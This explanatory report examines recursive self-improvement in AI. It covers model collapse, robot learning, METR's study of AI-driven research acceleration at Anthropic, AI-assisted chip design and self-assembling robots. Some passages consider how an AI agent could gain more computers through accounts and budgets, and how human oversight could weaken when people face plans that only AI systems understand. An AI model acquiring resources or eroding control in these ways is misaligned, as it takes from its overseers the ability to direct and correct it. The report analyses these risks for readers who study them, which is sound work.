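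A model trained on another model's output often loses information. Suppose that 1% of a model's sentences concern a rare disease, and that its successor trains on 100 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, so that the successor never learns about it and cannot pass it on. Larger samples slow the loss. Researchers call this decline over successive generations model collapse. It is most likely when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, and keeping the original data can change the outcome considerably.

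How much outside data would prevent the drift? In the simplest model that Zenil and colleagues use, each generation learns from a mixture in which a share α comes from the outside world and the rest from the previous model. After t rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

With no outside data, the whole error remains. With a constant share of 10%, about 35% of it remains after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. The error still approaches zero if the share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. For example, if the share runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the remaining error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1). If it runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., more than half of the error always remains. The revised text therefore drops the claim that every generation needs some fixed minimum of outside data. The formula leaves out the sampling losses described above, so real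 models may need more outside data than it predicts.

The argument applies to loops in which the model supplies its own data, targets and grades. It does not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose tests come from outside, or programs that mastered Go through self-play, where the rules of the game determine who won. Zenil and colleagues accept this. They distinguish autonomy from isolation, because a system could work without people and still run experiments, read instruments and submit its proofs to a checker. High loop closure therefore doesn't imply collapse. They also exempt current frontier systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, from their description of purely statistical models, although they still consider these systems limited.

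Chen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model receives only unlabelled questions, filters its own answers, and is trained on the ones it accepts. The model's results in mathematics, science and programming improved. A plausible explanation is that it already had the relevant knowledge but used it unreliably. Zenil and colleagues' argument allows for this, since processing cannot add information about the world but can make existing information easier to use. Such gains should stop once the model reliably uses what it knows.

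### Why robots learn more slowly

A robot's outside check comes from the world, which it observes through imperfect sensors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of an arm that repeatedly misses a grasp. Its controller may lack the right recovery movement, or its model of contact may be wrong, so that it mistakes a light touch for a firm hold. The arm may have solved the problem before without saving the solution, or it may keep choosing the wrong kind of repair. Each cause requires a different remedy, and the failed grasp alone does not show which cause is responsible. If the success detector is also wrong, the arm can train itself to repeat the mistake.

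Robot trials also need time, supervision and often someone to put the objects back, whereas a coding agent can test many versions at once. Early work on self-taught grasping used tens of thousands of real attempts. More practice doesn't guarantee progress either, because data that robots collect by themselves often bring modest gains that level off or even reverse.

Simulation avoids most of these problems, but some difficulty remains. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write, test and repair programs for a simulated two-armed robot. The authors work for robotics and technology companies. The models wrote programs that passed the final exam on four of seven tasks, and most of those programs were first drafts that needed no repair. On the hardest task, the programs succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 trials but triggered 3 to 16 emergency stops, and the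 exam allowed none. Repairing an earlier program gave better results than starting afresh in all eight controlled comparisons. Further controls suggested that most of this advantage came from having the earlier program to build on, and only a little from feedback on how it had performed.

Rare accidents are especially hard to learn from. Bai and colleagues point out that 100 trials without an emergency stop show only that the true rate is probably below 3.6%. By the same calculation, lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 trials without a stop. If each trial took a minute, a real robot would need more than 60 hours to test one version of its software, and it would have to start again after every change.

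Accidents can permanently damage a robot, and even successful practice wears down its gripper and shifts the calibration of its sensors, so the robot is physically different after a month of training. If an engineer then replaces the worn gripper, a movement the robot learned with the old one may no longer work.

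## How far do AI systems already improve their successors?

AI systems already help companies build better ones, and at Anthropic they have probably sped up progress considerably. People still direct the research and make the most important contributions. The best evidence comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied a whole laboratory, including its staff and computers, whereas experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine follow agents that edit their own harness.

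### METR's study of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop it. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trains and runs its models, figures on staff and computation, and internal survey results. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

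The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, for example, it would now rise by 19. METR's own comparison, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

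Most of the METR staff who worked on the project think that, as of October 2026, Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement, and it is wider than the confidence interval because it also accounts for weaknesses in the index. The interval reflects only how precisely METR could estimate the index's growth. The team disagreed somewhat about how to read the evidence.

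METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Improvements tend to become harder to find, and past progress relied on ever more computation. To speed up, a company would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The result depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. The unreleased models make it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue this. The unreleased models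 are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave shortly before in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model.

### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Larger training runs may still account for much of Anthropic's progress, but if training computation grows at the same rate as before, it can't explain why progress has sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

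METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Progress can speed up because people find a better way to train models, even if AI did little of the research. The research organisation Epoch AI found an earlier case of this. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four capability measures, then checked which curve best predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival cannot by itself explain a further acceleration after October 2025, though better methods of training them might explain some of it.

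Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the estimate for Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is different from a company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

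Even if the employees were right, the laboratory might speed up far less than they did. A researcher who plans an experiment 12 times as fast still has to wait for the chips to run it. If planning used to take two days and the run takes ten, the whole cycle shrinks from twelve days to a little over ten. The planning might also be better, and if there are enough chips, the researcher might run several experiments at once.

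Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, considers what a claim of fourfold productivity would mean if taken literally. The gain would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work without AI but do four hours of work in each hour, with meetings and thinking sped up as much as coding. The paper considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems were that useful at the time.

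Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less work to write, people also write programs they would not previously have bothered with, such as a tool for viewing the results of one experiment. Projects can then use more code than before, so eight times as much code need not mean eight times as many projects.

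Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that each line of new code is as good as the old code and no wordier, but Anthropic's warning casts doubt on that assumption. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, checked the mathematics but no person other than Kwa did.

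### What the models do and what people do

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less, though METR saw some signs that this will change soon. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the study in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In his summary, one of them is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

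In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work. If those models tend to overstate what Claude did, the 26% figure is too high, though the same tendency would also have inflated the February figure.

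The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of speed. AI might lead a quarter of the projects because people have handed over the routine ones, while the difficult ones take as long as ever. Or it might lead none and still double the pace of every researcher it assists. METR's study and Anthropic's figure measure different things, so neither can confirm the other.

The same month, OpenAI, a rival company, announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction, with people setting the research priorities, and carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. A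 system that needs help can still save its supervisor a lot of time, but the supervisor has to notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance both machine learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Company figures don't measure how good the research is. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a small independent test of this, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 investigate the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not have learned in training. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

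Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may judge an approach more harshly if it differs from their own. Companies have since trained stronger models. Even so, the test suggests why a laboratory could work faster and still need its researchers. An agent that can build and run an experiment saves them weeks of work, but only if someone else can tell which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *AI4AI Survey* found the same division of work across hundreds of studies.

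### Do benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration?

AI systems do best on well-specified tasks, which have a clear statement and an answer that someone can check. Anthropic's index consists largely of such tasks, but a large part of research is deciding which question to ask. A critic could therefore accept that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at the tasks in the index but doubt that they are improving twice as fast at research. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and is less certain about how far the result extends to broader, vaguer tasks.

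The bias matters less when comparing the two periods. The index also favoured checkable tasks before October 2025, so a constant bias would raise both rates and leave their ratio roughly the same. The bias could create the appearance of acceleration only if it had grown, which could happen if Anthropic had recently directed more of its training at tasks with checkable answers. But METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, in which case the true acceleration could be larger.

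Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, according to METR, so a return to normal could look like an acceleration. In the same example, suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 but would have risen by 13 in more typical conditions. A rise of 19 points would then be only about 1.5 times the normal rate.

### Faster progress and easier progress

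Besides training models, laboratories use computation to run finished ones, which is called inference. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that coding agents and automatic data analysis run on inference computation, which every leading laboratory has increased enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball also describes other readers' doubts, including those of David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some objected that the public version of the study lacks rigour, and others that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

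The growth of inference computation does not show that METR was wrong to credit AI. Agents run on chips, so a laboratory that relies more on agents will use more inference computation, just as one that hires more people pays more in wages. METR's staff also had data on how much Anthropic spent running agents.

The objection matters more to whether improvement is getting easier. A laboratory that doubled its pace by running ten times as many agents would use less of its researchers' time for each gain, but five times as much agent computation. METR's headline figure cannot show whether Anthropic's models pass Sunehag's test for a recursive gain, because it measures progress per year, not progress for a given amount of work. The study is therefore good evidence that AI has made improvement faster. It is much weaker evidence that each improvement reduces the work needed for the next, and whether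 the feedback could sustain itself depends on that reduction.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. About the redactions, METR could disclose only that they had been made and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, which they did. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

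According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to keep its confidential information from helping other developers speed up. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially valuable and could also show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The explanation is plausible, but the redactions hide the evidence from the people best placed to find a mistake in the study, such as researchers at rival companies. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

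In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa compares the public and private versions of a report from August 2026. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two, which makes the redactions matter more.

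METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the study appeared, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress, but the study also drew attention to risks that could worry them. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

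If Anthropic releases the models the estimate depends on, other evaluators can run the benchmarks themselves and check whether the scores continue the steeper trend. This would test whether progress has accelerated, but not whether AI caused most of the acceleration. McCandlish also wrote on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress.

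### Weak and strong recursion

Ball distinguishes two ways a technology can contribute to its own improvement. In weak recursion, the technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball argues that this is the normal pattern in the history of technology. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people do not qualify, because each generation passes on knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

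On this distinction, METR's study is strong evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. Ball suspects that human researchers usually define the well-specified tasks, following objectives set by managers and executives. The other evidence fits his reading. Claude leads some of Anthropic's work under supervision, OpenAI's research intern works to human priorities, and in the test by Kirgis and colleagues the agents could do the engineering but did not produce results that the original authors accepted. Ball's reading also agrees with Anthropic's view in June that the field had not yet reached full autonomy. He works for one of the companies concerned, though he states that his views are his own.

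Weak recursion is broader than the kind of recursive self-improvement in which gains make later gains easier. A railway that carries its own rails grows faster than one supplied by horse and cart, but its hundredth mile may be no easier to lay than its tenth. Most tools that people use to make better tools would count as weak recursion.

The two categories also leave a wide gap between them. Suppose AI systems propose, run and assess every experiment in a laboratory, while a human committee meets once a month to choose among research plans the systems have drafted. This would not meet Ball's definition of strong recursion, because people still make a decision that matters. Yet it would be much closer to strong recursion than to using an iron hammer, and the committee might find it hard to reject a plan that only the systems fully understood. Ball insists that people should keep control in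 practice as well as in name. He also expects that weak recursion alone could make AI capabilities grow faster over the next year or so than ever before.

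## What would it take for an AI system to extend its own hardware?

An AI system could extend its hardware by obtaining more existing computers, by designing better chips, or by building and fitting new parts itself. Obtaining more computers takes money, contracts and electricity, all of which people control. AI already does part of chip design, but a finished design can take another two years to reach data centres in large numbers. A few robots have added parts to their own bodies, but only ready-made parts that people had put within reach.

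### Obtaining more computers

The quickest way for a program to get more hardware is to rent it. A customer opens an account with a cloud provider, adds a payment method and starts machines in the provider's data centre. An agent with the login details and a budget could do this by itself, since the work is filling in forms and running commands. But somebody has to give it the account and the budget, and the account holder or the provider can end its access.

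Agents inside an AI company share the computers the company already has. Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that companies must divide their capacity among paying customers, training future models and open-ended research. When customer demand rises, less is left for research in the short term. An agent that asks for ten times as many chips for its experiments is therefore asking managers to turn customers away or delay a training run.

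An agent can also gain computing power by making better use of existing machines. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best, suggested a better way to spread work across Google's data centres. According to Hindustan Times, the change saved 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. That is a large number of machines at Google's scale, but AlphaEvolve can recover the same waste only once.

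After that, somebody has to pay for new data centres. In October 2025 the analyst Gil Luria told The Independent that OpenAI had made nearly $1 trillion in commitments on revenue of $15 billion. Many of its deals used circular financing, in which a supplier invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys the supplier's technology. Such deals depend on investors and suppliers expecting enormous revenue growth, so an agent would need far more than access to a company bank account to arrange one.

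Even with enough money, adding computers can still be slow because they need electricity. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that data-centre power currently limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does. Connecting a site to the grid often takes longer than building it and delivering the chips, so some operators generate their own power on site. Colossus 2, xAI's giant data centre, relies heavily on its own generation while its grid connection lags behind.

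OpenAI's agreement with the chip company Broadcom gives an idea of the timescale. The two companies plan to install custom AI chips that will draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Tom's Hardware reports that installation was due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. An AI system might plan such a project better than people do, but crews would still have to lay the cables and utilities would have to approve the connections.

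### From a chip design to a working data centre

Better chips make every experiment cheaper, while adding more chips of the same kind does not. If AI systems design better chips, and their successors use those chips to design even better ones, hardware becomes part of the improvement loop.

Designing a chip starts with its architecture, meaning its main parts and how data moves between them. Engineers describe the circuits in code and test that code in simulation, which they call verification. Software then turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires, which the designers send to a manufacturer. This last step is called tape-out. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, put the usual cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. They work for Verkor, a startup whose product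 automates chip design, so they have a reason to stress how slow the usual process is. But HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a similar timeline of two to three years from concept to tape-out for a high-performance chip.

Verification often takes more than half of the spending, because an update can't repair a faulty circuit. The manufacturer projects the layout onto silicon through a set of masks, one pattern at a time, building up the layers that form the circuits. For the most advanced chips, the masks alone cost more than $30 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). A serious mistake requires new masks and another wait for the factory. After fabrication, a packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory together and connects them, and other companies build the finished chips into servers and racks.

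Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, shows how long these stages take. The dates below come from Shan and colleagues, and the account of who did what comes mainly from HotHardware.

| Stage | Who does the work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | OpenAI, with Broadcom | Mid-2024 to November 2025 |
| Fabrication and packaging of the first chips | Reportedly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC | About six months |
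| Testing of the first chips | OpenAI | About three months by late August 2026 |
| Volume production and installation | TSMC for the chips, Celestica for the server racks | Gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year |

The six months are an inference from Shan and colleagues, who wrote nine months after tape-out, when OpenAI had been working with actual chips for three months. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño for customers' queries in late 2026, so some chips should reach data centres well before most of them do.

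OpenAI says the project was much faster, taking nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues put it at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI started hiring the team. Both figures are short for a chip of this kind. But even if the design had taken no time, most of the chips would still have arrived about two years after the start.

A two-year wait for new hardware greatly reduces the yearly value of a better design. Suppose an AI system finds a design that gives 30% more computation for the same money, but data centres take two years to start running on it. If the next design has to wait for those data centres, computation per dollar grows by 30% every two years, or about 14% a year (√1.3 ≈ 1.14). Doubling the design gain to 60% would raise the yearly growth to about 26%. Halving the delay instead would raise it to 30%, so faster factories and construction could matter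 more than better designs.

The example assumes that the designs come one after another, but in practice a company can start its next chip while the last one is still in the factory. If it starts one every year and each is 30% better than the one before, computation per dollar grows by 30% a year once the first arrives. The delay still matters for recursion, because each chip has to be designed on computers from about two years earlier. Data centres also keep old chips in use, so their average machine improves more slowly than the newest.

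### What AI has contributed to chip design

Google's AlphaChip, the oldest of the well-known systems, uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of a circuit on the surface of a chip. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip on three generations of Google's AI chips. AlphaChip does not produce the architecture or the rest of the design, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Commercial tools similarly search through many versions of a design that engineers supply. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, reports power savings of up to 25% for customers of one such tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

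AlphaEvolve can change what a circuit does as well as where it goes. *From AGI to ASI* lists improvements to circuits in production chips among AlphaEvolve's results. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a system called ArchAgent on top of AlphaEvolve and used it to design a cache replacement policy, the rule that determines what a processor discards from its small, fast memory. In two days, ArchAgent found a policy that made processors 5.3% faster than the best previous policy did on a set of Google's workloads. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, it took 18 days to achieve a 0.9% gain. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that people still supplied the new ideas and guided the language model, which worked out the details.

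Jalapeño is the best example of AI-assisted circuits reaching silicon. OpenAI compared several of these circuits with versions designed by people. According to Tom's Hardware, AI improved one type of multiplier by 56%, a block that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers by 21%, and an accumulator, which keeps running totals, by 10%. The unit that multiplies matrices became 10% smaller, and the unit that applies one operation to many numbers at once became 8% smaller. These last two figures better indicate the benefit to the whole chip, because a large improvement to one multiplier affects only part of the unit that contains it. OpenAI has not fully explained the conditions of these comparisons.

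In early tests, Jalapeño did more work per unit of power than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI supplied the figures, and Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. How much AI contributed is less clear. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very able team. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which saves time with or without AI.

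AI also wrote much of the software that runs on the chip. Jalapeño needs highly tuned programs for each kind of calculation, some about 3,000 lines long. People were closely involved at first, but OpenAI's coding agent Codex later wrote working versions without help from the company's specialists. This also affects the delay, because a new chip is of little use until it has such programs.

Verkor has gone further towards full automation, but only in design and simulation. Krishna and colleagues describe in *Design Conductor* how an agent turned a 219-word specification for a simple processor into a complete layout in 12 hours. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote and tested the code for each part, and compared the whole processor's behaviour with that of a trusted simulator. When a test failed, it traced the fault and tried again. The resulting processor would be about as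 fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody has manufactured it and that the layout uses an academic model of a production process.

The agent made mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably avoid. It once reasoned that fewer lines of dependent code would give a shorter path through the circuit, as if the code ran line by line like ordinary software. It also needed very exact specifications, and without a stated limit on clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a much slower processor. Timing reports from the design tools eventually exposed such errors, but Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced human architects would remain critical.

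Their second version, which used newer language models, took on the much harder job of designing a circuit for TurboQuant, a method for compressing the memory a language model uses while it writes. Google announced TurboQuant on 24 March 2026, and by early May the agent had a design. It had worked for about 80 hours and chosen the architecture itself from the published method and about a page of instructions. Krishna and colleagues knew of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent is unlikely to have copied one. It laid the circuit out for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. Using an FPGA avoids the wait for a factory, but a chip made for a single purpose is usually faster and uses less power. The full simulation covered only very short texts, of 64 tokens, because the team had too few servers for longer ones.

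Another startup, Architect Labs, claimed in August 2026 that AI had done almost all the work on its Redwood chip. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's system produced and verified the circuits in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models with more than a billion weights, but Tom's Hardware reports that it too exists only on an FPGA. The company also claims that Redwood does 3.4 times as much work per unit of power as a small Nvidia computer, but this figure is based on a projection of how a manufactured version would perform.

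If agents can cut design from two years to a few weeks, companies could try many more designs and make chips for purposes that don't currently justify the cost. Krishna and colleagues expect teams with such agents to take the most complex designs to tape-out in three to six months. But manufacturing would then take up nearly all the remaining time, and a company that produced ten times as many designs would still compete with everyone else for the same production lines.

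OpenAI also still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers for chips, because Jalapeño runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports. Jalapeño can still help improve later models, because the agents that help with research run on the same kind of chip as the models that answer customers.

### Robots that add parts to their own bodies

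To extend its own body, a robot needs parts that it can handle, but it doesn't need a data centre. Researchers have worked since the late 1980s on modular robots, which consist of many similar units that can join and separate. The review *Toward Growing Robots* lists several whose modules assemble themselves on a table or in a tank of fluid. One of these robots grew to 30 modules. The robots assembled themselves from modules that researchers had already made.

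A team at Columbia University went further in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2025. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, defines robot metabolism as growth in which a robot uses only its own abilities and help from robots made of the same components. People may supply energy and parts, but no other kind of machine may help with the assembly. The team's module, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that extends from 28 cm to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. By itself, it can only crawl forwards and backwards.

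The experiment used seven links. Three of them joined to form a triangle, and three others formed a star. The triangle and the star then connected to make a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick. With the extra link it moved 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope, because each step took 16 seconds instead of 36, although each step covered less ground. The speed varied a lot because the robot tended to turn and drift off course.

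Besides supplying the links and their charged batteries, people built a carpeted course almost four metres long, with slopes, the ledge and the obstacle placed where simulations had shown they would help. An operator controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard, partly by starting movements the team had programmed in advance. The fold into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the team adjusted the course and the operator learned to steer. It worked on the sixth try after the final adjustment.

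Wyder and colleagues tested whether the shapes could form without an operator by simulating 2,000 runs in which the links received random commands. The flat shape of six links appeared in 44.3% of runs, but the tetrahedron never appeared. They argue that it would have appeared with enough runs, since the operator had shown that it was possible. That may be true, but a robot that relies on random commands could take a very long time to add its next part.

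Two further tests are closer to what a self-maintaining robot would need. In one, a tetrahedron dropped a link that had shut down, then picked up a replacement and walked on. In the other, a robot that already had its walking stick reached down through a gap and lifted a flat group of links so that they could close into a new tetrahedron. Once the team had settled on the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. One robot's growth had made it easier for others to grow, which is a small physical version of the feedback in recursive self-improvement. But people had worked out the method over 61 trials, and the robots kept no record they could use to improve it.

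To fit itself with a suction cup, the warehouse arm would need abilities that the Columbia robots lacked. Those robots picked up and attached a part under remote control, while people decided what the robots needed and how they should use it. The robots also made none of their parts. Each link takes more than $200 worth of materials, including motors and electronics that the team bought. Wyder and colleagues plan to add sensors and train controllers that can move the links without an operator, which would supply some of the missing abilities. Manufacturing the links would be a separate problem, which a machine would have to solve before it could reproduce from local materials.

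Hod Lipson, who directs the Columbia laboratory, thinks such abilities are necessary because people will not be able to maintain all the robots society comes to depend on. "Robots must ultimately learn to take care of themselves," he said in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*.

### Does recursive improvement require control of hardware?

Peter Bentley, the University College London professor who makes control of hardware a condition of recursive self-improvement, would probably be unimpressed by this evidence. He told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that programs in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have improved through feedback for decades, and that the much greater challenge is to build a system that can do the research behind a more powerful successor without depending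 on human expertise and physical infrastructure. The number of companies needed to produce Jalapeño supports his point about dependence.

Software has improved very quickly on hardware that other people made. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and perhaps six for recent models. After one year at the threefold rate, the same 100 chips could do training that would previously have taken 300.

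AI can produce some of these gains itself. In early 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months reducing the time it took to train a small chatbot on a single computer with eight graphics chips. He cut it to just over two hours, then handed the job to an agent. Within about a week the agent had cut it to 1 hour and 39 minutes, an 18% improvement on the same hardware. According to Hindustan Times, Karpathy found none of the agent's changes particularly novel, but he had missed them. At a much larger scale, AlphaEvolve found a better way to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1%.

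These examples also meet part of Bentley's demand for testing in the real world. A training program runs on computers, so running and timing it is a real test. The demand is much harder to meet for hardware. OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5% of measurements on the chip, but the company had to wait for the chip before it could take those measurements. By August 2026 a revised chip was in the factory, with changes that should give about 25% more performance per unit of power.

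However, the historical rate of algorithmic progress can't show how fast software would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. Algorithms improved during a decade in which the computation used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold each year. Researchers had more and more chips to test ideas on, and some methods may work only at a large scale. Karpathy's agent did work with fixed hardware, but only for a week and on a model about as capable as one from 2019. New frontier models still use more computation than their predecessors despite gains in efficiency, so progress depends on how fast companies build data centres.

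Bentley's objection is therefore more convincing as a prediction that a system improving only its software will eventually run short of improvements than as a definition of recursive self-improvement. How soon that happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and on how much computation it takes to test them.

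## What does communication between machines add?

Machines can pass on some kinds of learning far faster and more exactly than people can, so a group that shares its discoveries can learn much more than any member could alone. It is less clear that a group solves problems better. In experiments, a single AI agent with about as much computation as a group often does as well or better, except on jobs that divide into separate parts.

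### How machines pass on what they learn

Messages are the channel most like human conversation. One agent writes text, and another reads it as part of its input. As *From AGI to ASI* points out, a language model can take in several books in seconds, whereas a person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for one book of 100,000 words. But a message carries only what the sender put into words, so it can lose as much detail as a human explanation. The receiving agent also loses what it learned when the task ends, unless a program saves it.

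Shared files and memory make the lesson last. If an agent records that a program crashes on large files, any agent with access to the note can use it months later. Chen and colleagues class such additions to the harness as the most lasting kind of improvement during deployment, because they can accumulate indefinitely. As with manuals written for people, the reader has to find the right note and apply it correctly.

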